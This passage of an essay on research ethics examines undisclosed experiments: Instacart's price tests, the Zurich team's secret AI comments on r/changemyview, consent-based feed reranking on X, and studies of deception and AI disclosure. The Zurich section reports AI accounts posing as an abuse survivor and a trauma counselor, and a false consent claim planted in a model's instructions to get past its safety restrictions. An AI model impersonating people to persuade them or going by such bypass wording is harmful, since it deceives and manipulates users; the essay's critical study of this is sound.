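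The public reaction is harder to interpret. Few people would call either $3.99 or $4.79 outrageous for eggs, so the anger seems to support Meyer's finding that people can accept two policies and still reject a test comparing them. But many critics were objecting to the use of personal data, which Instacart denies, and people were already worried about food prices when the story appeared. Those who complained were also not a random sample of shoppers.

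### What has happened since

Instacart ended all price tests on individual products on December 22, 2025, less than two weeks after the investigation appeared. In *Ending Item Price Tests on Instacart*, the company promised that two families who buy the same items from the same store at the same time will now see the same prices. Stores may still charge different prices at different branches. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, retailers and brands may also keep testing promotions and discounts. Two families who see the same listed price may therefore still pay different amounts after coupons.

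The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, said it was "disturbed" by the reports, and Reuters reported on December 17 that the agency had opened an investigation. The next day Instacart agreed to refund customers $60 million, but that settlement concerned delivery fees and subscriptions, not the price tests. In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked the company for information under a state law that requires businesses to disclose when they use personal data to set prices. If Instacart's tests were as random as it says, that law would not have required it to tell shoppers about them.

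The law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow is bringing individual arbitration claims for people who used Instacart to shop at certain chains between 2023 and 2025. Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reports that DoorDash plans to buy Instacart for about $17 billion.

On October 28, 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, DoorDash, Target and Walmart, to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, gig workers' pay. The orders are part of a market study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law (James 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Each company has 45 days to reply after receiving its order, so the first answers are due around mid-December. The FTC is mainly interested in prices based on personal data, but it also asked for the tools and procedures behind them, and the answers may show whether other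 companies run random price tests that their customers don't know about.

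## The consent-first view: no experiments on people who have not agreed

People who put consent first think researchers should not experiment on anyone who has not agreed, even if the risk is small or the result would be useful. Their best-known recent case is an experiment run by University of Zurich researchers on Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums, between November 2024 and March 2025. It tested whether AI-written comments could change people's minds. Much of the dispute about consent also applies to trials of AI-designed rules, although this experiment did not test such a rule, because no program ranked, allocated or priced anything.

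### The experiment on r/changemyview

On the forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". The forum has nearly four million members, and its rules ban bots and undisclosed AI-written comments.

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They excluded posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three treatments. In the first, language models received only the post. In the second, they also received another model's guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas wrote in the style of the forum. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies,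 and a model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. An account that looked like an ordinary member's posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The researchers began with 34 accounts, but Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the other 13 kept posting, at about 10 to 15 posts a day. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the total as 1,783 comments.

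Some of these accounts falsely claimed personal identities and experiences. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the forum's moderators list accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators later released an archive of the comments with Reddit's permission. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of them and found that 43% claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a personal history. These claims actively deceived readers, which goes well beyond failing to disclose that an AI was writing.

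The researchers also gave false information to the model that profiled users. Its instructions stated that these users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports, but no user had done so. Alpert and Adams (2025) say in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the purpose was to get around the models' safety restrictions. The statement did not deceive participants, who never saw it, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that consent was unimportant, because the researchers evidently expected a model to be more willing to profile people who had agreed.

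A member of the team reviewed every comment for harmful content. Under the plan, which Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*, this review could happen "before or shortly after" a comment appeared, so users might already have read a comment before a reviewer rejected it. Reviewers also had to delete any comment that disclosed that an AI had written it.

### The persuasion figures

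The draft reports how often each kind of comment won a delta:

| Comments | Won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the poster's personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI in the forum's style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The first two rows are too close to tell apart, so profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, produced no measurable gain.

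The gap between the AI and human members is large, but it rests on fairly little data. The AI commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI won roughly 70 deltas. People who were not persuaded may have been more likely to delete their posts, which would inflate the rate. But even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would still be about 6.6%, more than twice the human figure.

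The comparison with humans has other weaknesses. Members choose which posts to answer and may quickly write a single line, while the AI skipped posts that called for recent knowledge and submitted the best of 16 attempts. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the personalized AI still did better than 99% of them. But Alpert and Adams point out that the study had no controls for bots and trolls, so some of the supposed people on either side may have been programs. A delta also reflects what someone was willing to say in public that day, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted.

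The invented identities make the result even harder to interpret. A user who gave a delta to a supposed abuse survivor may have been persuaded more by the false testimony than by the argument. Jaidka and Ahmed could not separate the two either, because the released archive does not show which treatment each comment belonged to.

### The committee's advice and the aftermath

The university's ethics committee for arts and social sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. It called this study exceptionally challenging. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The committee could only advise. The researchers told the forum's members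 and moderators about the study only after they had finished collecting data, and they knowingly broke the forum's rule on AI. Their draft nevertheless states that the committee had approved the study. According to the moderators, the committee had authorized arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again.

On March 17, 2025, the researchers wrote to the moderators. They apologized for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers wanted to debrief the forum and were surprised by the hostile response (*The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen*, 2025). The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said that the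 risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

The moderators told members on April 26, 40 days after finding out themselves. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands against the university and the team. Reddit banned the accounts. By the end of April the researchers had decided not to publish, and the university had promised a stricter review process that would include consulting online communities before experiments on them. It also said it would investigate the case and its own procedures. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers later apologized for the discomfort they had caused and permanently stopped using the data. One researcher told a colleague that the team was receiving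 dozens of death threats.

### The researchers' defence

The researchers said that people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them, so they could learn what a malicious user of AI might achieve only in an "unaware setting". Earlier studies had relied on paid volunteers in artificial conditions. The researchers also argued that the setting was unusually fair because people on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their views. They said the ethics committee had accepted that asking for consent first was impractical.

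This is a serious argument for not labeling each comment, but it does not explain why the researchers left out the moderators, who could have approved the experiment in advance without telling members which comments to suspect. The moderators have said they would have declined, but the prospect of refusal does not make asking impractical. Companies face a similar problem when they hire people to test whether burglars could get into their offices. Most of the staff may know nothing about the test, but the testers have the owner's permission.

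Members had asked for counterarguments, but in a forum that banned undisclosed AI, and many probably gave weight to a reply because they thought the writer had lived through what it described.

A reader of Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* suggested that the researchers could have set up their own forum with looser rules, but expected that too few people would have come. If so, the experiment depended on a community that volunteers had spent years building, and it used their work in a way they had explicitly forbidden.

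### Why a low risk is not enough

The bioethicist Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, regards taking part in research as a service. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, she says that people who provide this service must learn about the risks, even low ones. On this view, researchers who do not ask are taking something that belongs to somebody else, even if they do no harm. A neighbor who borrows your car without asking has likewise taken something that was yours to lend, even if the car comes back washed and fully charged.

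The moderators apply the same idea to the forum as a shared space. They call it "decidedly human" and write that people do not come there to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented on. They add that even a well-designed study would have been wrong if conducted this way. A moderator told Retraction Watch that they gladly provide data and help, especially to researchers who approach them first, but object when researchers manipulate members instead of observing them.

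Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado, disputes that the risk was low. Fiesler wrote that manipulating people in online communities by deception and without consent is not "low risk", and that the members' reactions showed actual harm. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, had joined the forum to escape the hostility of other social media and told the Washington Post that the experiment left him feeling violated. Fiesler also thinks the experiment was much worse than Facebook's emotion experiment because it felt more personal.

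These arguments lead to different conclusions about trials of AI-designed rules. If harm were the only objection, a harmless trial would need no consent, and a careful housing association could test its charging queue on anyone. But if residents are providing a service by taking part, the association should ask them even when the expected delay is five minutes.

Hurst allows exceptions to the second argument, which would otherwise forbid a company from comparing two shades of blue on a button without asking each visitor. Hurst would let an ethics committee waive consent if the study adds no risk beyond those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify the waiver. The researchers must then tell people about the study as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask, and let them withdraw their data. Researchers working in a community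 also need permission from whoever looks after it, as they would from a school before studying its pupils.

The button would pass easily. The Zurich experiment fails on the missing permission alone. Hurst thinks that having an AI pose as a trauma therapist probably also made the experiment more than low-risk, but concedes that a committee might not have foreseen the impersonation. This position is more useful than an absolute ban, although it leaves a committee to decide how much the knowledge is worth, and the people who were never asked for consent may disagree with its decision.

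The platforms' main defence does little to justify the Zurich team's experiment. It assumes that a company could lawfully give either version of its product to everyone. The researchers did not own the forum, and its rules prohibited them from posting AI comments to even one member.

### From persuasion to rules

The persuasion figures don't measure how well an AI-designed charging queue or tax would work, and the ugliest features of the Reddit experiment, such as pretending to be an abuse survivor, have no obvious counterpart in such rules. But several other things that went wrong on Reddit could easily go wrong in a housing association.

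One problem is that the plan may change after it is approved. Suppose a committee approves a formula based on how promptly residents unplug their cars, and the designers then find that the formula works better if they also infer from the bookings who works nights. That is profiling, which the committee did not approve, and the designers should go back to it before using the new formula. This problem is likely to be common, because a program that searches for better rules may keep producing ones that use new information.

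How people find out also matters. The Zurich team had planned to debrief members but had not arranged it with the moderators, who controlled the forum's announcements and needed time to pursue their complaint. Members therefore went another 40 days without knowing about the experiment. An association can avoid this delay by agreeing on the date and wording of the debriefing message before the trial starts.

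Reviewing comments one at a time can also miss harm. A team member checked each comment for harmful content, but the false rape testimony still got through, presumably because the reviewers were looking for dangerous advice or insults, not invented life stories. A manager who approves each night's charging queue could just as easily miss that the same three households come last every time.

### The trouble with volunteers

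Asking for consent can skew a trial's results, because people who volunteer may differ from the people the rule would later govern. If residents could choose whether to join the new charging queue, those who unplug promptly would have the most to gain and might sign up first. Households that leave full cars on the chargers all night would stay out, and a formula designed mainly to change their behavior would appear to work perfectly. Volunteers also know they are in a study, which was the Zurich team's main complaint about earlier research.

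Researchers can study hidden persuasion, at least, without infiltrating a forum. OpenAI tested its models with material from r/changemyview, but it recruited testers to judge the arguments, as Alpert and Adams describe. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. These experiments answer much of the Zurich team's question about how AI compares with human persuaders, and they used far more data and no invented forum members.

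*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) came closer to the unaware setting. For eight weeks, some of the study's 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The Zurich researchers were therefore right that the setting matters, but the AI appeared much less persuasive in the more realistic setting here. People on r/changemyview may be easier to persuade than Kalla's participants because they have asked others to try to change their minds.

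### Re-ranking volunteers' feeds on X

The best evidence that consent can work on a live platform comes from Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025). In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they tested a ranking rule by changing the order of posts for 1,256 volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers wrote the rule and a language model applied it. Volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged the feed before it appeared on the screen, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation.

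An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains the procedure. Whenever a volunteer opened the feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A small program picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 checked each one for eight features, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. In one experiment the system moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted extra ones that the platform had recently recommended to other volunteers of the same party. Each experiment had a control group whose feed kept its original order. The feed took about three seconds longer to load for everyone, so the delay could not reveal a volunteer's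 group.

The study lasted ten days, and the feeds changed only in the last seven. Before and after, volunteers rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group afterwards, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in American public opinion. During the week, the added hostile posts also raised volunteers' anger by about 5 points out of 100 and their sadness by about 4, but neither effect was detectable afterwards.

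All the volunteers gave informed consent, could leave at any time without penalty, and received $20 for finishing. They knew they were in a study and had installed an extension for it, but the researchers told them only the essentials about the study's purpose. At the end, 74.2% said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that users "can't notice anything in terms of the reranking".

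This largely answers the objection about awareness, at least for a rule that works in the background. People can agree to a test without knowing what to look for. That does not let researchers leave out whatever they like. A sensible volunteer would want to know beforehand that the study might make their feed angrier, and a consent form can warn everyone of this without revealing who will get which feed.

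### What consent cost

The researchers recruited through two survey companies, Bovitz and CloudResearch, and lost people at every stage:

| Stage | Bovitz | CloudResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Started the screening | 4,293 | 1,333 |
| Installed the extension and opened X | 1,753 | 1,036 |
| Supplied enough posts to analyze | 1,688 | 998 |
| Had enough political posts to qualify | 1,373 | 604 |
| Joined the study | 1,155 | 508 |
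| Finished | 798 | 458 |

Only 22% of those who started the screening finished the study, but most of the others left for reasons other than objecting to it. The biggest loss, at the second stage on Bovitz, came mainly from people using phones or unsupported browsers. CloudResearch invited desktop users and mentioned the software in advance, and only 22% were lost there at the same stage. That figure probably understates reluctance, since people who didn't want to install an extension could ignore the invitation and not be counted.

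The people who remained were not typical. Two-thirds were Democrats and one-third Republicans, because the researchers admitted no independents and did not balance the parties. They used X on a computer, and at least 5% of their feed was political. Most of these restrictions came from the study's design rather than from asking permission. A platform running the test itself could have included phone users and still asked them first.

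Random assignment keeps the comparison among the volunteers valid, since all of them were willing to install the extension whichever feed they got. It is less certain that the rule would affect other users in the same way. The researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, but a study of this size could miss a moderate one. They could weight the answers to match the parties' shares of the population, but weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as willingness to let researchers rearrange one's feed.

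Asking for consent also made the estimate less precise. The true warming effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Facebook could detect far smaller effects because it used 689,003 people without asking or paying them. At $20 each, a sample of that size would have cost nearly $14 million. A company deciding how to rank posts for hundreds of millions of people might be able to afford that, but a university would have to accept the wider range or ask for less of each volunteer's time.

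A more basic limit is that each volunteer's feed could change without changing anyone else's. If X adopted the rule for everybody, people who write hostile posts would lose much of their audience and might write differently or leave. No sample of separate volunteers can show these effects, even if it is representative.

The charging queue has the same problem, though a partial trial is possible. If 75 of the 300 households agreed, the association could reserve three of the twelve chargers for them and run the new formula there, while the other households kept the old system on the remaining nine. Only people who had chosen the formula would be under it, and the association would learn whether it confuses them or leaves night workers without a slot. But the association would not learn what happens when the worst offender in the building has to use the same queue.

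## Does deception damage trust and later research?

Economists who defend the ban on deception rely on three factual claims. They say that people become suspicious after a researcher deceives them, that people who only hear about deception become suspicious too, and that suspicion changes behavior enough to spoil later experiments. The third claim matters most, because suspicion that didn't change how participants behaved wouldn't affect the results.

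### Learning of the deception

There is fairly good evidence that deceived people become suspicious. In *The Costs of Deception*, Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) reviewed the psychological research and called a 1998 experiment by Nicholas Epley and Chuck Huff one of the most careful. Participants took a reading test and received invented scores. Some then learned that the scores were false, while others heard an explanation that left this out. The informed participants were more likely to expect to doubt an experimenter's statements in future, and the difference lasted three months. However, they did not rate psychologists in general as less honest.

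Epley and Huff misled everyone in the experiment, so the extra suspicion came from learning about the deception. An honest debriefing can therefore cause some of the distrust that economists fear.

Ortmann and Hertwig also describe a survey of 255 psychology students in which a single deceptive experiment was enough to make students expect deception in other studies. This evidence is weaker because students who remember a deception may have been more suspicious to begin with.

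Suspicion is also hard to measure. Until the mid-1960s, about one in ten participants in conformity experiments reported suspicion. Between 1967 and 1973, after deception had become much more common in social psychology, 40% to 60% did. But participants do not always admit what they know. In two experiments published in 1973, an accomplice told participants about the study in advance. When the experimenter later asked whether they had heard anything, 30% to 80% lied, depending on the version of the experiment.

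Deception may also do less damage than unprofessional behavior by the experimenter. *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research* found that false instructions and false feedback did not harm participants' mood or their trust in researchers, but unprofessional behavior did.

### What suspicious people do differently

Ortmann and Hertwig found fourteen studies that compared suspicious and unsuspicious participants in conformity experiments. In ten, the suspicious participants conformed less, and in the other four there was no significant difference. The differences were mostly medium to large. Suspicion plausibly reduces conformity, because the pressure to conform comes from other people's answers, and a participant who thinks those people are actors has little reason to follow them. But independent-minded people may be both more suspicious and less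 inclined to conform, so suspicion may not have caused the whole difference.

Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the suspicion themselves. In eight studies, they warned some participants beforehand. Participants behaved differently if they were given details of the study's true purpose or told that they would definitely be deceived. A general warning that they might be deceived usually made no difference, which is encouraging for authorized deception because it relies on such a warning. However, one of the researchers, Phillip Finney, suggested that the warning may only have told participants what they already assumed. If so, the unwarned participants were just as suspicious, and comparing the two groups could not show how suspicion had affected both.

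People can also doubt a story and still act on it. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* notes that suspicious participants in several studies behaved as if they had believed what the researchers told them. They might have become suspicious only when asked about it afterwards, but the preprint found no evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception made participants overreport suspicion.

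### The Berkeley experiment

Julian Jamison, Dean Karlan and Laura Schechter deceived some participants in an experiment and then invited everyone back (*To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, 2008). They recruited 261 people, mostly undergraduates, from a subject pool at the University of California, Berkeley, that normally bans deception. Participants played a trust game in pairs. One player received $20 and could send any part of it to the other. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the other player chose how much to return.

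In half of the ten sessions, 132 people played with each other. In the other half, 129 people thought they had human partners but played against a program that imitated earlier players. They learned the truth while they waited for their pay, and all of them let the researchers keep their data. Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to an apparently unrelated study, with an extra $10 for coming. In all, 142 people returned.

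| Result | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| Women who returned | 65.8% | 43.2% |
| Men who returned | 48.2% | 64.6% |
| Average amount kept when dividing $20 with a stranger | $14.58 | $14.92 |
| Refused to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 65.3% | 67.7% |
| Made inconsistent choices between lotteries | 2.6% | 13.8% |

The overall difference in return rates was not statistically significant. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 5. Significantly fewer women returned after being deceived, but Gneezy cites the experiment as showing this for participants overall. Deceived men returned more often than undeceived men, although that difference is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Women made up 65% of those who returned in the undeceived group and 52% in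 the deceived group. A later researcher could therefore get a different mix of people even if the total hardly changed.

Jamison and colleagues expected deceived participants to keep more money and cooperate less, because they might suspect that their next partner was also a computer. Neither happened in the full sample. The two groups differed instead in the lottery task, which the researchers had included as a control because it involved no partner. Participants made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and the riskier one became more attractive each time. A consistent person switches to it once and does not switch back. Two of the 77 undeceived participants broke this pattern, compared with nine of the 65 deceived ones.

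The researchers suggest that some deceived participants had stopped taking the tasks seriously. More careful people may also have stayed away. Either would harm later research. If an extra 11% of participants answered at random, differences between groups would shrink by about 11%, and a researcher would need roughly a quarter more people to detect them. But the 11% estimate is based on eleven inconsistent people, and the true increase could be from about 2 to 20 percentage points.

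When Jamison and colleagues discussed the results with economists and psychologists, both groups thought the data supported what they already believed. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* (Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser, 2022) reports that a later replication lost only 8% of its participants between the two sessions and found no difference in behavior. That makes it more likely that the Berkeley result came from chance or from which participants returned for the second session.

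### Deception by another participant

Alberti and Güth (2012), in *Studying deception without deceiving participants*, avoided telling lies themselves by letting participants choose whether to deceive others. In each group of three, one participant acted as the experimenter and ran a game in which one of the other two divided €8 or €24 with the other. In 51 groups, the acting experimenter could secretly exclude the recipient and keep that person's share, and 46 did so.

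The other two then learned that this had been possible and played again under a rule that prevented it. On average, neither the people dividing the money nor the recipients changed their choices significantly. Their choices also did not differ significantly from those in 50 groups where nobody could be excluded.

This is a useful test of withholding because Alberti and Güth said nothing false about the acting experimenter's role and only left out part of it. An AI referee that the instructions never mention is a similar case. But participants had more reason to blame the acting experimenter than the researchers, and they knew that nobody could repeat the trick in the second game. We therefore can't tell from this finding whether they would have trusted new instructions from the same laboratory.

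### Online panels

A university can keep deceived students out of later experiments, but online workers may take part in studies by many unrelated teams. In the second of two experiments by Rahwan and colleagues, only 11% of the 1,209 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers said that no researcher had ever deceived them. The most common answer was that they had experienced four different kinds of deception.

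In the first experiment, 927 people flipped a coin ten times and received 5 cents for each winning flip they reported. In the second, people rolled a die and could earn up to 50 cents. Nobody checked the results, so participants could cheat. The researchers told some participants the study's true purpose, told others less and gave others a false one. One group read that the study was about "Juggling Clowns", an absurd claim chosen to provoke suspicion. That group became more suspicious but reported much the same winnings as the others.

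Workers who remembered past deception were more suspicious and read the instructions more carefully, but they were no more or less honest than other workers. The experiments were large enough to detect fairly small effects. However, a lie about a study's purpose does not change what a coin flip pays, so a suspicious worker had no financial reason to behave differently. The voting game between two referees was different because players had to believe that their votes counted.

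Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) used games that depend more on trust. According to the Psychonomic Society, they recruited more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online pools to divide money in several ways, and deceived none of them. Suspicious participants played no differently from the rest, and the analysis favored no effect of suspicion over an effect by more than 30 to 1. Past deception did not predict suspicion either, which contradicts both the Mechanical Turk results and the older student studies.

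Both teams relied on participants' memories of past studies, and people forget deception or never find out about it. The teams also studied only people still willing to take part, so neither sample could include someone who left a panel because a researcher had lied about a bonus. Such people might be the best evidence for the economists' argument.

Changing what online participants believe about a study may also do little to change their behavior. When Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told participants a study's hypothesis, their beliefs about the study changed but their behavior did not.

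At least one recruitment company has tried to limit the problem. Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?* allows researchers to deceive only people who have said in advance that they would be comfortable with a deceptive study. Participants cannot see whether a particular study uses this filter. This resembles authorised deception, except that people agree to deception in general and receive no warning about each particular study.

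Prolific allows researchers to present an AI as another participant. It also lets them promise a bonus that participants will not receive, as long as they correct this in the debriefing. Economists fear this kind of lie most. An economist could try to recruit only participants who have refused deceptive studies, if Prolific's system permits it. These participants should have encountered fewer lies, but they may also be more distrustful by nature.

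### Hearsay

Ortmann and Hertwig found little evidence that people become suspicious just from hearing about deception, though a few studies point that way. Students in 1978 rated psychologists as less truthful at the end of a semester than at the beginning, perhaps because their courses had covered famous deceptive experiments. In 1971, Zick Rubin and James Moore found that suspicion was more closely related to the number of psychology courses students had taken than to the number of deceptive experiments they remembered. But in the later survey of 255 students, suspicion was related to past deception and not significantly to courses taken.

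In 1987 Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr described an experiment in which a participant had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the five other participants said they had wondered whether it was staged. The most suspicious of them had studied psychology since high school, and another remembered reading about Milgram. Five people are too few to support a general rule, but the case shows that deception in research can do more than produce bad data. It can also lead people to doubt a real emergency.

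Ortmann and Hertwig gave two reasons why the evidence might be thin. Rumors are difficult to study because researchers need a comparison group that has not heard them. Psychologists may also have avoided the problem by recruiting beginners. In a 1989 survey of 326 psychology departments, 74% had a subject pool, and 93% of those departments recruited from introductory courses. Economists who use the same volunteers for years could not avoid the problem this way.

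Two later studies support the more relaxed view. In *Much Ado About Deception*, Barrera and Simpson (2012) tested direct exposure to deception in one study and indirect exposure in the other, and found that neither significantly affected the validity of results. But news of deception can now spread much further than gossip in a laboratory. The moderators' announcement about the Zurich experiment was open to nearly four million forum members, most of whom had never read any of the experiment's comments. The experiments described here do not measure how a scandal of that size affects people's willingness to believe researchers.

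### Whether debriefing repairs the damage

Psychologists rely on debriefing to correct participants' false beliefs. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed that debriefing can fail. They asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them scores unrelated to their answers. After the researchers explained that the scores were random, students who had received high scores still thought they were better at the task than students who had received low ones.

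A likely reason is that people look for explanations. A student with a high score might credit it to being a good listener, and that explanation still seems plausible after the score is withdrawn. In a second experiment, the researchers also described how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them, and doing so removed most of the effect.

Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point to a similar problem in court, where evidence can influence jurors' verdicts even after they are told to disregard it. They see some reason to doubt that retracting false information fully restores participants to their earlier state.

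The same could happen in the charging trial if a notice credited the new queue to an invented residents' committee. Residents might assume the committee had thought about neighbors on night shifts. They might still believe the queue allows for those neighbors after learning from a letter that there was no committee. The letter should therefore also explain which factors the program included and which it left out.

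An explanation also works only if people read it. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, workers with experience of deception spent an average of 13.4 seconds on the debriefing page, and those without it spent 7.8 seconds. At 240 words a minute, the first group had time to read about 54 words and the second about 31. A debriefing for such a panel should put the correction in its first sentence.

Many online participants never reach the debriefing. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* reviewed 42 deceptive studies, none of which had a reliable way to contact people who dropped out. These studies were 27% of the 157 online studies in the collection, so researchers were not using deception only as a last resort. The collection covers research on prosocial behavior, and other fields may differ.

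None of the published papers explained when or how participants learned that they could withdraw their data. Several teams replied that they had mentioned it in the consent form. But participants read that form before the deception, when they had no reason to think they might want their data back. They need the offer when they learn that they were deceived.

Prolific now requires researchers to debrief participants who withdraw or run out of time. It suggests explaining the deception on screen immediately after the deceptive part, or in a follow-up message. Only the follow-up message would suit a group game in which one player finishes early, because that player could tell the others about the deception. Researchers may not comply with the requirement. The APA's code already required a debriefing when the 42 teams ran their studies.

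### Which pools have the most to lose

Deception puts the most trust at risk in an economics laboratory that promises honesty and invites the same people back. The Berkeley experiment drew its participants from a pool of this kind, and its results justify some caution, though they do not show that one deceptive study ruins the next. The risk is lower in a psychology department that recruits new students every semester, because most participants leave before their suspicion can affect many studies.

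Most workers on Mechanical Turk remember being deceived before, but only 17% of those in the coin-flip experiment suspected deception in it. Giving workers on such panels one more false purpose for a study seems to do little harm to simple tasks. This does not justify lying to them about pay or partners, because the Mechanical Turk experiments did not test such lies and trials of AI-designed rules often depend on both pay and partners.

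None of this research involved tenants, employees or patients. The housing association cannot replace 300 distrustful households with new recruits, and it needs them to believe its other notices, including those about fire alarms and rent. A lie could therefore do much more damage to a landlord than to a laboratory, which would lose a few volunteers.

### An experiment that could settle the question

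A decisive experiment would recruit people who had just joined a participant pool, so that researchers knew their full history, and randomly assign them to six groups. One group would take part in an honest study. Three would each be told a different lie, about the study's purpose, their partner or their pay, and then be fully debriefed and paid any money owed. The fifth would take part in the honest study and then read about a deception elsewhere, to test the effect of hearsay. The sixth would learn afterwards that an unidentified referee had been an AI, to test whether withholding information does the same damage as lying.

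A different team would then invite everyone back over the following six months. It could offer half of each group a normal fee, to see who stays away, and the other half a fee large enough to bring nearly everyone back. If deceived people behaved differently even when almost all of them returned, the people themselves would have to have changed.

The team should not rely on asking participants whether they feel suspicious. *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes* describes several problems with such questions. A choice with money at stake would be more informative. For example, participants could choose between £2 now and a promise of £3 next week. If the deceived groups took the £2 more often than the honest group, that would show they doubted the promise more.

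The experiment would need about 770 people on the normal fee in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in return rates like the one at Berkeley. It would need as many again on the higher fee, for a total of about 9,200 people, and researchers would have to lie to half of them to measure the harm. That total is nearly twice the number who played the main voting experiments with the AI referee.

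## Does telling people that an AI made the rule change the result?

Researchers who hide an AI's role usually do so because they expect people to behave differently if they know about it. Several experiments support this, but the reaction varies considerably and sometimes favors the AI. The reaction also affects what a trial should measure, because a rule that works well while nobody knows its origin may work badly once people find out.

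### A bot that passed as human

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. Participants played at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot called S++, a learning program that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes persistent defection.

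Before the game, the researchers told participants whether their partner was a human or a bot. For about half of them, this was false:

| Actual partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Bot | 160 people | 188 people |

Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, but they cooperated less with any partner they had been told was a bot. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did by the second and third, even after the researchers allowed for how the partner had played. Participants cooperated more with a bot that passed as human than with a real human. When they knew the partner was a bot, cooperation was about ten percentage points lower, which erased the bot's advantage. The gap lasted for all 50 rounds.

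Part of that loss may have come from the bot's learning. S++ keeps a running target for its payoff and becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation as that target falls. People defected more when they knew they were playing a bot, which lowered the target further. An AI-designed rule that keeps learning during a trial could get worse in the same way if people distrust it.

The researchers truthfully told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, and added that, according to the data, people did better if they treated it like a human. This made essentially no difference.

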